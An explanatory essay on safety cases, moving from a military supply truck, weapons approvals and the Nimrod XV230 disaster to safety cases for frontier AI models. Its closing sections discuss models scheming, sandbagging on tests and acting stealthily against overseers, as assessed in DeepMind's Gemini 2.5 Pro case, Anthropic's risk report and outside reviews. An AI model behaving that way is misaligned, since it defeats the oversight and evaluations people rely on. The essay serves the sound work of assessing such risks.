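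The choice of unit can hide a large risk to one person. At 10,000 km per truck per year, a fleet of 20 trucks would have about 2,000 encounters with people a year and kill one person about every 50 years. If 200 of those encounters involved the same gate guard, the guard's chance of being killed would be about one in 500 a year. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has long suggested a limit of one in 1,000 a year for workers. The guard's risk would be twice that limit, even though the fleet met its target.

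A good target therefore needs at least two numbers, one for the fleet and one for the most exposed person. A team that meets its target should still have a duty to reduce risk further, because otherwise it may have no reason to fit a cheap safeguard.

### An urgent need in a war zone

Suppose a commander abroad wants to use the truck at night on a road under enemy fire. The safety case covers only daylight on the base, so the Ministry of Defence expects an updated risk assessment first. The operating duty holder cannot judge the new risk tolerable and passes it up the chain.

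If nobody can make the risk ALARP and tolerable, it must be referred to the Secretary of State. The executive duty holder normally does this, but a senior duty holder can go directly when time is short. The Ministry of Defence says the activity should then stop unless there is an "overwhelming and previously ministerially endorsed operational imperative". Because ministers must have endorsed the imperative beforehand, a commander cannot invent the justification after an accident. The ministry concedes in a footnote that a duty holder may be unable to stop an activity that is critical to an essential operation.

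In the ministry's scheme, urgency can justify even an otherwise unacceptable risk, in actual or imminent combat or to save a life. But a detector that has not been tested at night remains unproven at night however urgent the mission is, and a minister should know this before deciding whether to approve it. If a contractor operates the truck as a service, it generally cannot use the ministry's exemptions from safety law and can face prosecution.

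### Risk to civilians

Replacing a human driver with software on the same road also moves risk from soldiers to villagers. Suppose a human driver has a one in 1,000 chance of being killed by enemy fire on each run. The driverless truck meets one villager per run, fails to detect one in 100 in the dark, and kills one in ten of those it fails to detect. Both options lead to an expected one death per 1,000 runs, so on these figures the truck passes an overall equivalence test despite the shift in who bears the risk.

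The villager has no place in the chain of duty holders. On 1 September 2026 the Ministry of Defence published two accounts of tolerable risk. The first describes it as "a level of risk that we are willing to accept". The second refers to a willingness "by society as a whole" to live with a risk in return for benefits. A villager abroad is not part of the "we" in the first account and may get none of the benefits in the second.

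The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires projects to identify everyone an AI system might affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the impact on each group. The assessment is more useful if it reports harm to civilians separately, because a single total could hide risk shifted from soldiers to civilians. The accountable person can then decide openly whether to slow the supply truck near houses, even if that exposes its load to more fire.

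### An autonomous weapon

Weapons are harder to judge because some of the harm is intentional. Braun and colleagues separate three kinds of risk and illustrate them with a ground-based air defence system that fires missiles at approaching aircraft.

- **Unintended harm** includes an accidental launch, or debris that falls on a street after a successful interception.
- **Intended harm** is the destruction of the attacking aircraft. Reducing this risk would defeat the purpose of the weapon, so military decisions and the law of armed conflict govern it.
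- **Harm from the threat itself** is what the attacker would do if nobody fired.

Braun and colleagues propose comparing all three with and without the weapon in place. This is more complete than looking at accidents alone, because people also die when a city is left undefended. But the estimate of harm from the threat depends on guesses about an enemy, and an official who wants the weapon can easily guess high. Braun and colleagues also argue that the comparison does not unfairly shift risk between groups, because it weighs benefit and harm within the same scenario. That is doubtful, since debris may kill people in a district that the attacking aircraft would never have reached.

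Suppose a learned classifier identifies incoming aircraft and fires without asking an operator each time. If it labels an airliner as a missile and shoots it down, the harm is unintended, even though every part may have worked as designed. Several approvals are relevant to that error, and each has a different test.

| Decision | Main question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety acceptance | Is the remaining risk of unintended harm low enough? | The accountable person in Britain, or the US official who matches the risk grade |
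| Legal weapons review | Would international law prohibit this weapon in some or all circumstances? | The government, on its lawyers' advice |
| JSP 936 approval | Are the ethical risks justified, with meaningful human control? | British officials or ministers, depending on the risk |
| Directive 3000.09 review | Does the design allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force? | Senior Pentagon officials |

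Britain must carry out the legal review under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The US has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers need to know how the weapon will perform, so they may use the same test results as the safety team. A weapon can still pass either the legal or the safety assessment and fail the other. For example, a lawful weapon may be too likely to explode in storage.

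DoD Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 edition allowed autonomous weapons but required realistic testing and, unless the weapon was exempt, approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Certain defensive systems supervised by an operator were exempt from this senior review, including some that protect occupied bases from sudden missile or air attacks. The air defence system might therefore be exempt from the senior review, but it would still need a legal review and safety acceptance. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The Pentagon has been changing its acquisition rules since 2025, so a programme should check for later amendments before relying on these exemptions.

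## How safety cases fail

Officials who accept risks based on a safety case need it to be accurate. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 14 people on board. The year before, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case that classed the risk of such a fire as tolerable.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on its way to a surveillance mission over Afghanistan when it refuelled from a tanker aircraft. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew sent a Mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot flying above them then reported that the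 Nimrod had exploded.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers, and he worked in Ministry of Defence offices with some of its staff. But in *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington thought the review's conclusions and its naming of the people responsible left no doubt about its independence.

According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, entered a bay next to a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct. Manufacturers had created this danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding cooling equipment that used it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the overflow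 valve and the duct both worked as designed, so it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had failed. Engineers who looked only for broken parts would have missed the hazard.

### What the Nimrod safety case claimed

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod safety case had begun in 2001 and cost about £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority later compared the result with the real aircraft.

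| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

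The leak estimate was obviously implausible. If it meant one leak per million flying hours for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night. The safety case also overlooked the route the fuel probably took, even though earlier flights had shown that fuel could run back along the fuselage and re-enter through joints.

People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected much of this. But none of those at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

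The checks failed as well. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the duct, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of the unfinished work at the handover meetings in 2004. The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person, did not read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004, while the project was still under way, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but nobody connected the rupture with H73 in time.

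Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems' response that the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined". That may be true, but it does not excuse the claim that the bay had a fire suppression system.

Haddon-Cave also blamed pressure from above. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation pursued a 20% cut in costs while repeatedly reorganising and abolishing safety posts. A review team warned in 1998 that falling resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed the warning as uninformed crew-room comment. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project leaders' failures but did not excuse them.

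He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is likely but not certain, because the ministry would still have had to pay for a repair or stop using the duct in flight.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave used the phrase "paper safety" for documents that declare equipment safe and replace the work of making it safe. He found the same faults in many other military safety cases.

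One cause is that authors assume the conclusion. The Nimrod fleet had flown for 30 years, so everyone involved already believed it was safe and treated the safety case as a record of something they knew. Every error in the table made the aircraft look safer than it was. Investigators were looking for errors that hid the fire risk, so the table is not a fair sample. Still, an author who expected to find danger would probably have checked whether the fire suppression system existed.

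Safety cases can also be long without being well thought out. Haddon-Cave wrote that contractors made reports long to give them a "thud factor" and to justify their invoices, and that minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Diagrams can be just as misleading. For example, a box might state that the team has acceptably mitigated all hazards and refer to the hazard log, but a reader would have to check the log to learn that 40% of its entries are still open.

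Outsourcing a safety case separates its writers from the people who know the equipment. Some consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they wrote about. BAE Systems knew the Nimrod's design but needed the air force to explain how crews used the duct and what condition mechanics found it in. The ministry has to rely on contractors for most engineering, so it needs enough expertise of its own to question their work.

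Errors go uncaught when independent review is weak. QinetiQ was a separate company, but this did not help because its staff approved reports they had not read. Auditors often check only whether a team followed its process. A former railway inspector made the same complaint at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The weakness was therefore known before work on the Nimrod safety case had finished. The ministry still does not have to appoint an independent auditor to every project.

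### Leveson's objection

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) identifies confirmation bias as a problem that writing safety cases more carefully might not solve. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people wanted the country to adopt safety cases. She recalled this in an email discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), and listed confirmation bias first among her objections.

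Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to show that the supply truck is safe will look for successful tests and for reasons to discount failed ones. Leveson points out in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that almost any system has some evidence in its favour, so a determined team can always produce an argument that its system is safe. If she is right, a persuasive safety case is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

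Leveson prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers start from the harm and work out how the system could cause it. In STPA, the method she developed, they take each command in the system and ask how it could be dangerous. For the truck's brake command, they might find that:

- the command never comes, because the detector misses a crouching soldier;
- it comes when it should not, and the vehicle behind hits the truck;
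- it comes too late, because the detector recognises the person only at 4 metres;
- it ends too soon, because someone has fallen below the camera's view and the truck moves off again.

This gives the team a list of things to prevent without asking anyone to defend the design.

The main reply is that other methods are also open to confirmation bias. Leveson argued in the email discussion that a required process is not subject to it, but another engineer answered that any regulatory regime is vulnerable. Peter Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, asked why confirmation bias did not badly affect the engineers who approve designs for the US civil aviation regulator. His question looks less decisive since the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute the crashes to a failure to deal with the hazard of a single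 faulty sensor. The crashes show that civil certification can also miss a fatal hazard, though not that confirmation bias was the cause.

The Nimrod case only partly supports Leveson. The team's hazard analysis had listed H73, and a grading system like the American one would not have helped if the same people had given H73 the wrong grade. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the Nimrod report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. In the report's summary, however, Haddon-Cave puts most of the blame on how people prepared and checked this particular safety case. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" when properly used.

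Leveson is right, however, that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of it. The sensible response is to use hazard analysis to find the dangers and a safety case to explain why the controls are enough. Def Stan 00-056 already requires both and accepts STPA for the hazard analysis.

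### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on the question. They work at the University of York, which developed one of the main safety case notations, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that teams always write safety cases at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

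*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support one of Leveson's criticisms of offshore safety cases. It also says she gave too much space to the Nimrod and too little to writers with other views. But offshore accident figures cannot settle whether her criticism is right. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain gave the industry a new regulator and changed other rules as well, so any improvement could have several causes.

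An experiment could test the narrower question of which method finds more flaws. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the truck's design, with some known flaws in it. One group would write a safety case and the other would look for ways the truck could hurt someone. If the second group found many more of the flaws, that would support Leveson's argument. The experiment would not show which method leads to fewer accidents, but it would be far more practical than waiting for accidents to happen.

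### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to draw attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. The armed forces and their regulator would write them, with a major role for operators and maintainers. The cases would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

He took part of this from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York, who advised teams to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work is needed. This is an improvement because an author who has to list the truck's uncontrolled risks can report poor performance in deep shadow without contradicting the document's title.

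His proposed definition of a risk case, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", is weaker. The word "confirmation" encourages the bias that Leveson describes. The definition also leaves out the argument, the evidence, the stated conditions of use and the test of tolerability.

The ministry adopted only some of this. It created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, but the authority's manual and Def Stan 00-056 still use the term "safety case" and define it as a structured argument. Contractors still usually write the safety cases for equipment.

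After the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were still often stores of evidence with nothing to connect it to the claims, and that people poorly understood how to develop them, especially during procurement. In 2016, a study it commissioned recommended clearer rules for safety cases based on argument and on the conditions of use. Renaming safety cases "risk cases" would probably not have solved these problems, because a team can also fill a risk case with documents that nobody reads.

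### The duty to look for counter-evidence

Clause 9.10 of Def Stan 00-056 deals with Leveson's objection more directly. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to do engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence", and to name the most effective methods in the safety management plan. A test that cannot fail does not meet this requirement. If the truck's team films only standing people in good light, the test cannot reveal that the detector misses crouching people.

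The clause does not specify how capable the work must be of finding counter-evidence. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate. A test of 100 approaches has less than a 10% chance of producing a miss, while a test of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of producing at least one. Both tests can find counter-evidence, so the accountable person should ask how likely each is to do so.

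One note to the clause covers autonomous systems, which may behave unexpectedly because of how they work. The Ministry of Defence tells contractors to analyse such behaviour and decide "whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence". The analysis is essential, but the wording suggests that behaviour must be one or the other. The Nimrod's overflow valve and duct worked as designed, yet together they probably caused the fire. Elsewhere in the standard, the ministry requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions, and they should read the note with that requirement in mind.

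The air force already knew about the leaks and the ruptured duct, but those facts did not change the safety case. Each item of counter-evidence therefore needs a named person who must either revise the claim it challenges or explain in writing why that claim still holds.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for doubts part of the safety case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They recommend that safety case authors write arguments whose conclusions follow deductively from the evidence and stated assumptions wherever possible, search systematically for defeaters, and record how they answered each one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the method's three perspectives: the positive argument, the doubts about it, and the unresolved doubts, which someone must accept.

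One claim about the truck is that, on the base's roads in daylight, the detector misses the person in the truck's path on no more than one approach in 10,000. The evidence is a test of 29,956 staged approaches without a miss. The test supports the claim with 95% confidence only if the usual conditions for such a test hold, including realistic traffic and correct scoring. The team writes each condition down as a separate claim, and reviewers challenge these claims.

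*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the Adelard templates, separates defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

| Defeater | Kind | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the soldiers in the test wore the same uniform | Undercutting | The team repeated the test with the other uniforms and civilian clothes | Resolved |
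| The team chose the network after seeing the final test results | Undercutting | Dated records show that it chose the network first | Resolved |
| Scorers counted late detections as successes | Undercutting | A separate team scored the recordings again | Resolved |
| In 4,000 encounters, laser scanners stopped trucks for three people the detector had missed | Rebutting | None yet | Open |

The last row is serious enough that the team should withdraw the claim, because a detector exactly at the permitted limit would miss three or more people in 4,000 encounters less than 1% of the time. The team might still be able to defend a different claim, that the truck as a whole is safe enough, because the scanner detected all three people.

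Some authors summarise such a list by counting how many defeaters have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes a notation in which three resolved defeaters out of four would be written 3|4. The count helps track work but is a poor measure of confidence, because a team could raise it to 13|14 by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them. In the Nimrod project, the fact that hazard H73 was open mattered much more than the number of open hazards.

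Defeaters would have helped the Nimrod team only if someone had written them. A reviewer could have asked for proof that the bay had a fire suppression system, and a mechanic could have answered by looking inside, but a reviewer who does not read the reports will not ask. Teams that write their own defeaters may also choose ones that are easy to answer. *Assurance 2.0* allows for countercases, which are arguments against the system's safety. People who gain nothing from approval should write these countercases.

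The ministry could test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. If they found 12 of 20 planted errors and six real ones, the safety case probably contained about ten real errors, with four still to find. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, so it probably understates how many remain. Teams also need a way to make sure that people read the list of doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is an attempt to describe and manage these doubts, called defeaters, more systematically.

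### What learned components make worse

Test results for a learned component are often given as a single accuracy figure, which doesn't show that the component is safe. Suppose one image in 1,000 from the truck's camera shows a person. Software that never reports anyone would be 99.9% accurate but miss every person. Even if the figure means that the detector finds 99.9% of people, a fleet that meets 2,000 people a year will miss two, ten times as many as the target allows. A safety case should therefore state how many people the detector will miss, in what conditions, and what will happen to them.

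Engineers can also come to accept odd behaviour as normal. The Nimrod fleet had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and people stopped treating the leaks as a warning. Haddon-Cave called this "normalisation of deviance". The truck's detector might stop detecting people in rain capes for three images and then detect them again in time to brake. This breaks no written requirement, and an engineer can easily dismiss it as normal for a neural network, but it may be an early sign that the detector will one day miss someone in a cape altogether. The team should decide before the truck enters service which oddities count as counter-evidence, such as any person going undetected for three images in a row. Someone outside the team should investigate them.

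A long record of success encourages people to believe that a system is safe, whatever its safety case shows. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, but for many of those years it had no permanent refuelling equipment, so its record was poor evidence about the safety of the aircraft that caught fire. Similarly, a detector's past record is poor evidence of how it will perform after it is retrained or after uniforms change, and a retrained network looks no different from the outside.

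The pressure to outsource is also stronger, because the supplier may be the only organisation with the training images and the skill to interpret them. Automated tests can then produce thousands of pages of results that the ministry's staff cannot question.

All this can draw attention away from the hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from failing to verify that a system met its specification and safety requirements. They trace the accidents to errors in the requirements or in earlier steps, such as hazard analysis. Learned components make verification difficult too, so a team may spend most of its effort measuring the network. For the truck, the team might run 30,000 approaches to show that the detector finds people standing or crouching in the road, without considering what the truck will do after someone falls underneath it.

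## Safety cases written for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models face the truck team's problem on a larger scale. Nobody has written down everything a general-purpose model should do or everything people will use it for. Researchers have proposed safety cases for these models anyway, and a few companies have published arguments detailed enough for outsiders to check.

### Borrowing the definition

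In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues recommended safety cases for advanced AI systems, noting that six British industries already used them. Later that year Marie Buhl and colleagues adapted the Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, asking for an argument that a system is safe enough to be deployed in a particular way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the idea spread quickly. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, use the Clymer and Buhl papers to define safety cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024.

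The Ministry of Defence's definition concerns a given application in a given environment, and a general-purpose model has no single application. Frontier safety cases therefore tend to limit the harms they cover instead of the uses. The truck's safety case covers every way the truck could hurt someone, but only on certain roads in daylight. A frontier safety case may cover a very wide range of uses but address only catastrophic harm, which Clymer and colleagues defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Such a safety case could be sound even if the model gave one patient fatal medical advice.

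### What companies have committed themselves to

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both made safety cases part of their published safety frameworks. DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could become dangerous without extra protection. They cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company's normal procedure is to review a safety case before release.

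Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 and now publishes periodic risk reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that this third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

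Flexibility is reasonable when test methods change every few months, but the company that wants to release the model also decides when to relax the rule. A defence contractor would need the ministry's agreement to drop a clause of Def Stan 00-056.

### Arguing that a model cannot do the harm

Arguments for a frontier model's safety usually take one of three forms, each of which has a rough counterpart for the supply truck.

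| Argument | Claim about the model | Counterpart for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause the harm even if it tried | The truck is too light and slow to injure anyone |
| Safeguards | It could cause the harm, but other measures would prevent it | A laser scanner stops the truck when the detector misses someone |
| Alignment | It could cause the harm, but it will not try to | The detector reliably finds people |

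Developers have relied most on inability arguments, because these let them avoid proving anything about a model's aims. The team first identifies the abilities a model would need to cause the harm. It then shows that the model fails tasks that need the same abilities. Finally, it argues that the model would do no better in real use than in the tests. The AI Security Institute's sketch of a safety case about cyberattacks takes this form.

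The statistics are the same as for the truck, but a failure is now evidence that the model is safe. If a model attempts a task 30 times and never succeeds, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 10%. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 21% chance of failing all 30 attempts, but would succeed about 50 times in 1,000 attempts at similar tasks. A success rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore matter in a product with millions of users.

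If the truck's team films its test approaches badly, the detector misses more people and the safety case gets weaker. But if an AI company tests a model with poor instructions or without the tools it will have in use, the model fails more tasks and the safety case looks stronger. The model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

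### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's leading models, lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, divide the argument into two branches:

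1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth, or the situational awareness, or both.

Stealth here means the model's ability to act without its overseers noticing. Situational awareness means its knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as how its developers are using it. If both branches are true, the conclusion follows, because a model that lacks either ability lacks something it would need. A critic therefore has to show that one of the branches is false or that the evidence for it is weak.

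DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own analysis of threats, which includes a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. The second branch rests on the model's poor results on test tasks that stand in for the two abilities.

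### What the outside reviewers did

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months, and published their findings in April 2026. Most of the authors belonged to an AI governance group at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. They used Assurance 2.0, the method built around searching for defeaters. Robin Bloomfield, one of its inventors, was a co-author.

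Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the reviewers would not influence one another. The team then made its own list of ways the model could lead to severe harm, checked every step of the argument for defeaters, and weighed the evidence. It also wrote three countercases arguing that the safety case did not justify deployment. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, to offset the authors' bias towards their own argument.

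DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing the case and its tests, and called the case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

### A claim with missing definitions

The most basic problem was that the reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming, because the safety case does not define "severe harm". In other work, the company described it as harm consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

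They also found no model of the system, meaning a description of its parts and surroundings. The case left unclear whether its claim covered only the language model or also any tools, long-term memory and guardrails added to it. The case was meant for "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Tests of a model without tools would provide little evidence about the same model working on Google's search engine with access to company software.

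Barrett and colleagues also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. This affects how fair their review is, because they applied the standard they thought suitable for a deployment decision. Some of the gaps they found would be acceptable in an exploratory paper, but the gaps are serious if DeepMind did rely on the case.

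### Two accidents as counter-examples

The reviewers tested the first branch by looking for cases of severe harm that needed no stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases a single change got through ordinary checks.

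DeepMind supported its argument with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage shows that they can. A defender of the case could reply that these incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns a model that causes harm deliberately. However, if ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change that nobody has concealed, a model might not need exceptional stealth to cause a disaster.

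The Knight Capital example is weaker because the losses were below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Even the CrowdStrike outage might not count as severe under DeepMind's phrase about harming humanity. The safety case does not define "severe", so whether the counter-example succeeds depends on the definition used.

The evidence for situational awareness had a similar gap. Barrett and colleagues checked the sources DeepMind cited and concluded that they support the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum a model needs to cause severe harm.

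### How much the test results support

For the second branch, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose a model that lacks an ability fails a set of tests 99% of the time, and a model that has it fails 10% of the time. If a model fails, an assessor who started at 50% should be about 91% confident that it lacks the ability. If the tests leave out tools that the model will have in use, a model with the ability might fail 60% of the time, and the same result should leave the assessor only about 62% confident. Barrett and colleagues did not publish figures of this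 kind because they thought the inputs would be too subjective. They also found that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and that several of the stealth tests overlapped, so the tests provided less evidence than their number suggested.

The case has no clear expiry date either. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an early alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level. But many of these abilities make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve them. Unlike the truck's detector, a frontier model can become more dangerous when its developers succeed in improving it, and this can invalidate an inability argument. The reviewers wanted the case to specify which results would do so.

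DeepMind listed several defeaters for its safety case but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. It said only that it expected the case to hold in the near future. In British defence terms, the company had recorded open doubts that no one had formally accepted.

The review shows that outsiders can find important flaws from published material in a few months. It is weaker evidence that Assurance 2.0 was responsible, because an inventor of the method helped to apply it and no second team reviewed the same case using a different method. Four person-months is a long time for a company that may release several models a year. The reviewers thought that with closer contact they could have sent the case back for the missing system description before doing the rest of the work.

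### From safety case to risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's deployed models as practice for possible future obligations. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published its second regular report, which covered February to July 2026, in mid-August.

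Such a report overlaps with a safety case, but it starts from a different question.

| | Safety case | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this system safe enough for a stated use? | How much catastrophic risk do the company's models pose? |
| Scope | One system in one environment | Many models over about six months |
| Timing | Before use begins, with later updates | After the period it covers |
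| Result | A claim that officials accept or reject | A rating, such as "very low" or "low" |

The periodic form has an advantage for AI companies because they change models often and use some of them internally before release. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to assessments of a single model at release. The disadvantage is that after the risk is rated, someone still has to decide whether a "low" risk of catastrophe is acceptable and what the company must do if the risk rises.

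Despite its name, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains much of the structure of a safety case. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
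5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
7. The analysis of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

This argument is broader than DeepMind's because it combines inability, alignment and safeguards. If one claim fails, others may still hold. Claim 7 also makes explicit the assumption, unstated in many safety cases, that the authors have thought of the important dangers.

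But claims worded this way are hard to check. Suppose claim 6 means that safeguards would work 60% of the time. The two claims together then leave a risk of 0.4% if "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 1%, or 4% if it means 10%. The US military's risk grades have the same weakness, which is why programmes must document the numbers behind them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies generally do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. Anthropic's claims are structured, but a reader cannot easily compare them with another company's.

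### What METR concluded

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. METR provided the main outside check on that rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

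They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is the most damaging criticism, because an assessment that would probably give a "low" rating either way provides little evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

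METR's agreement therefore depends mostly on claim 1, the inability claim. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and the second is that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. An official reading both documents should recognise that the rating could quickly become outdated.

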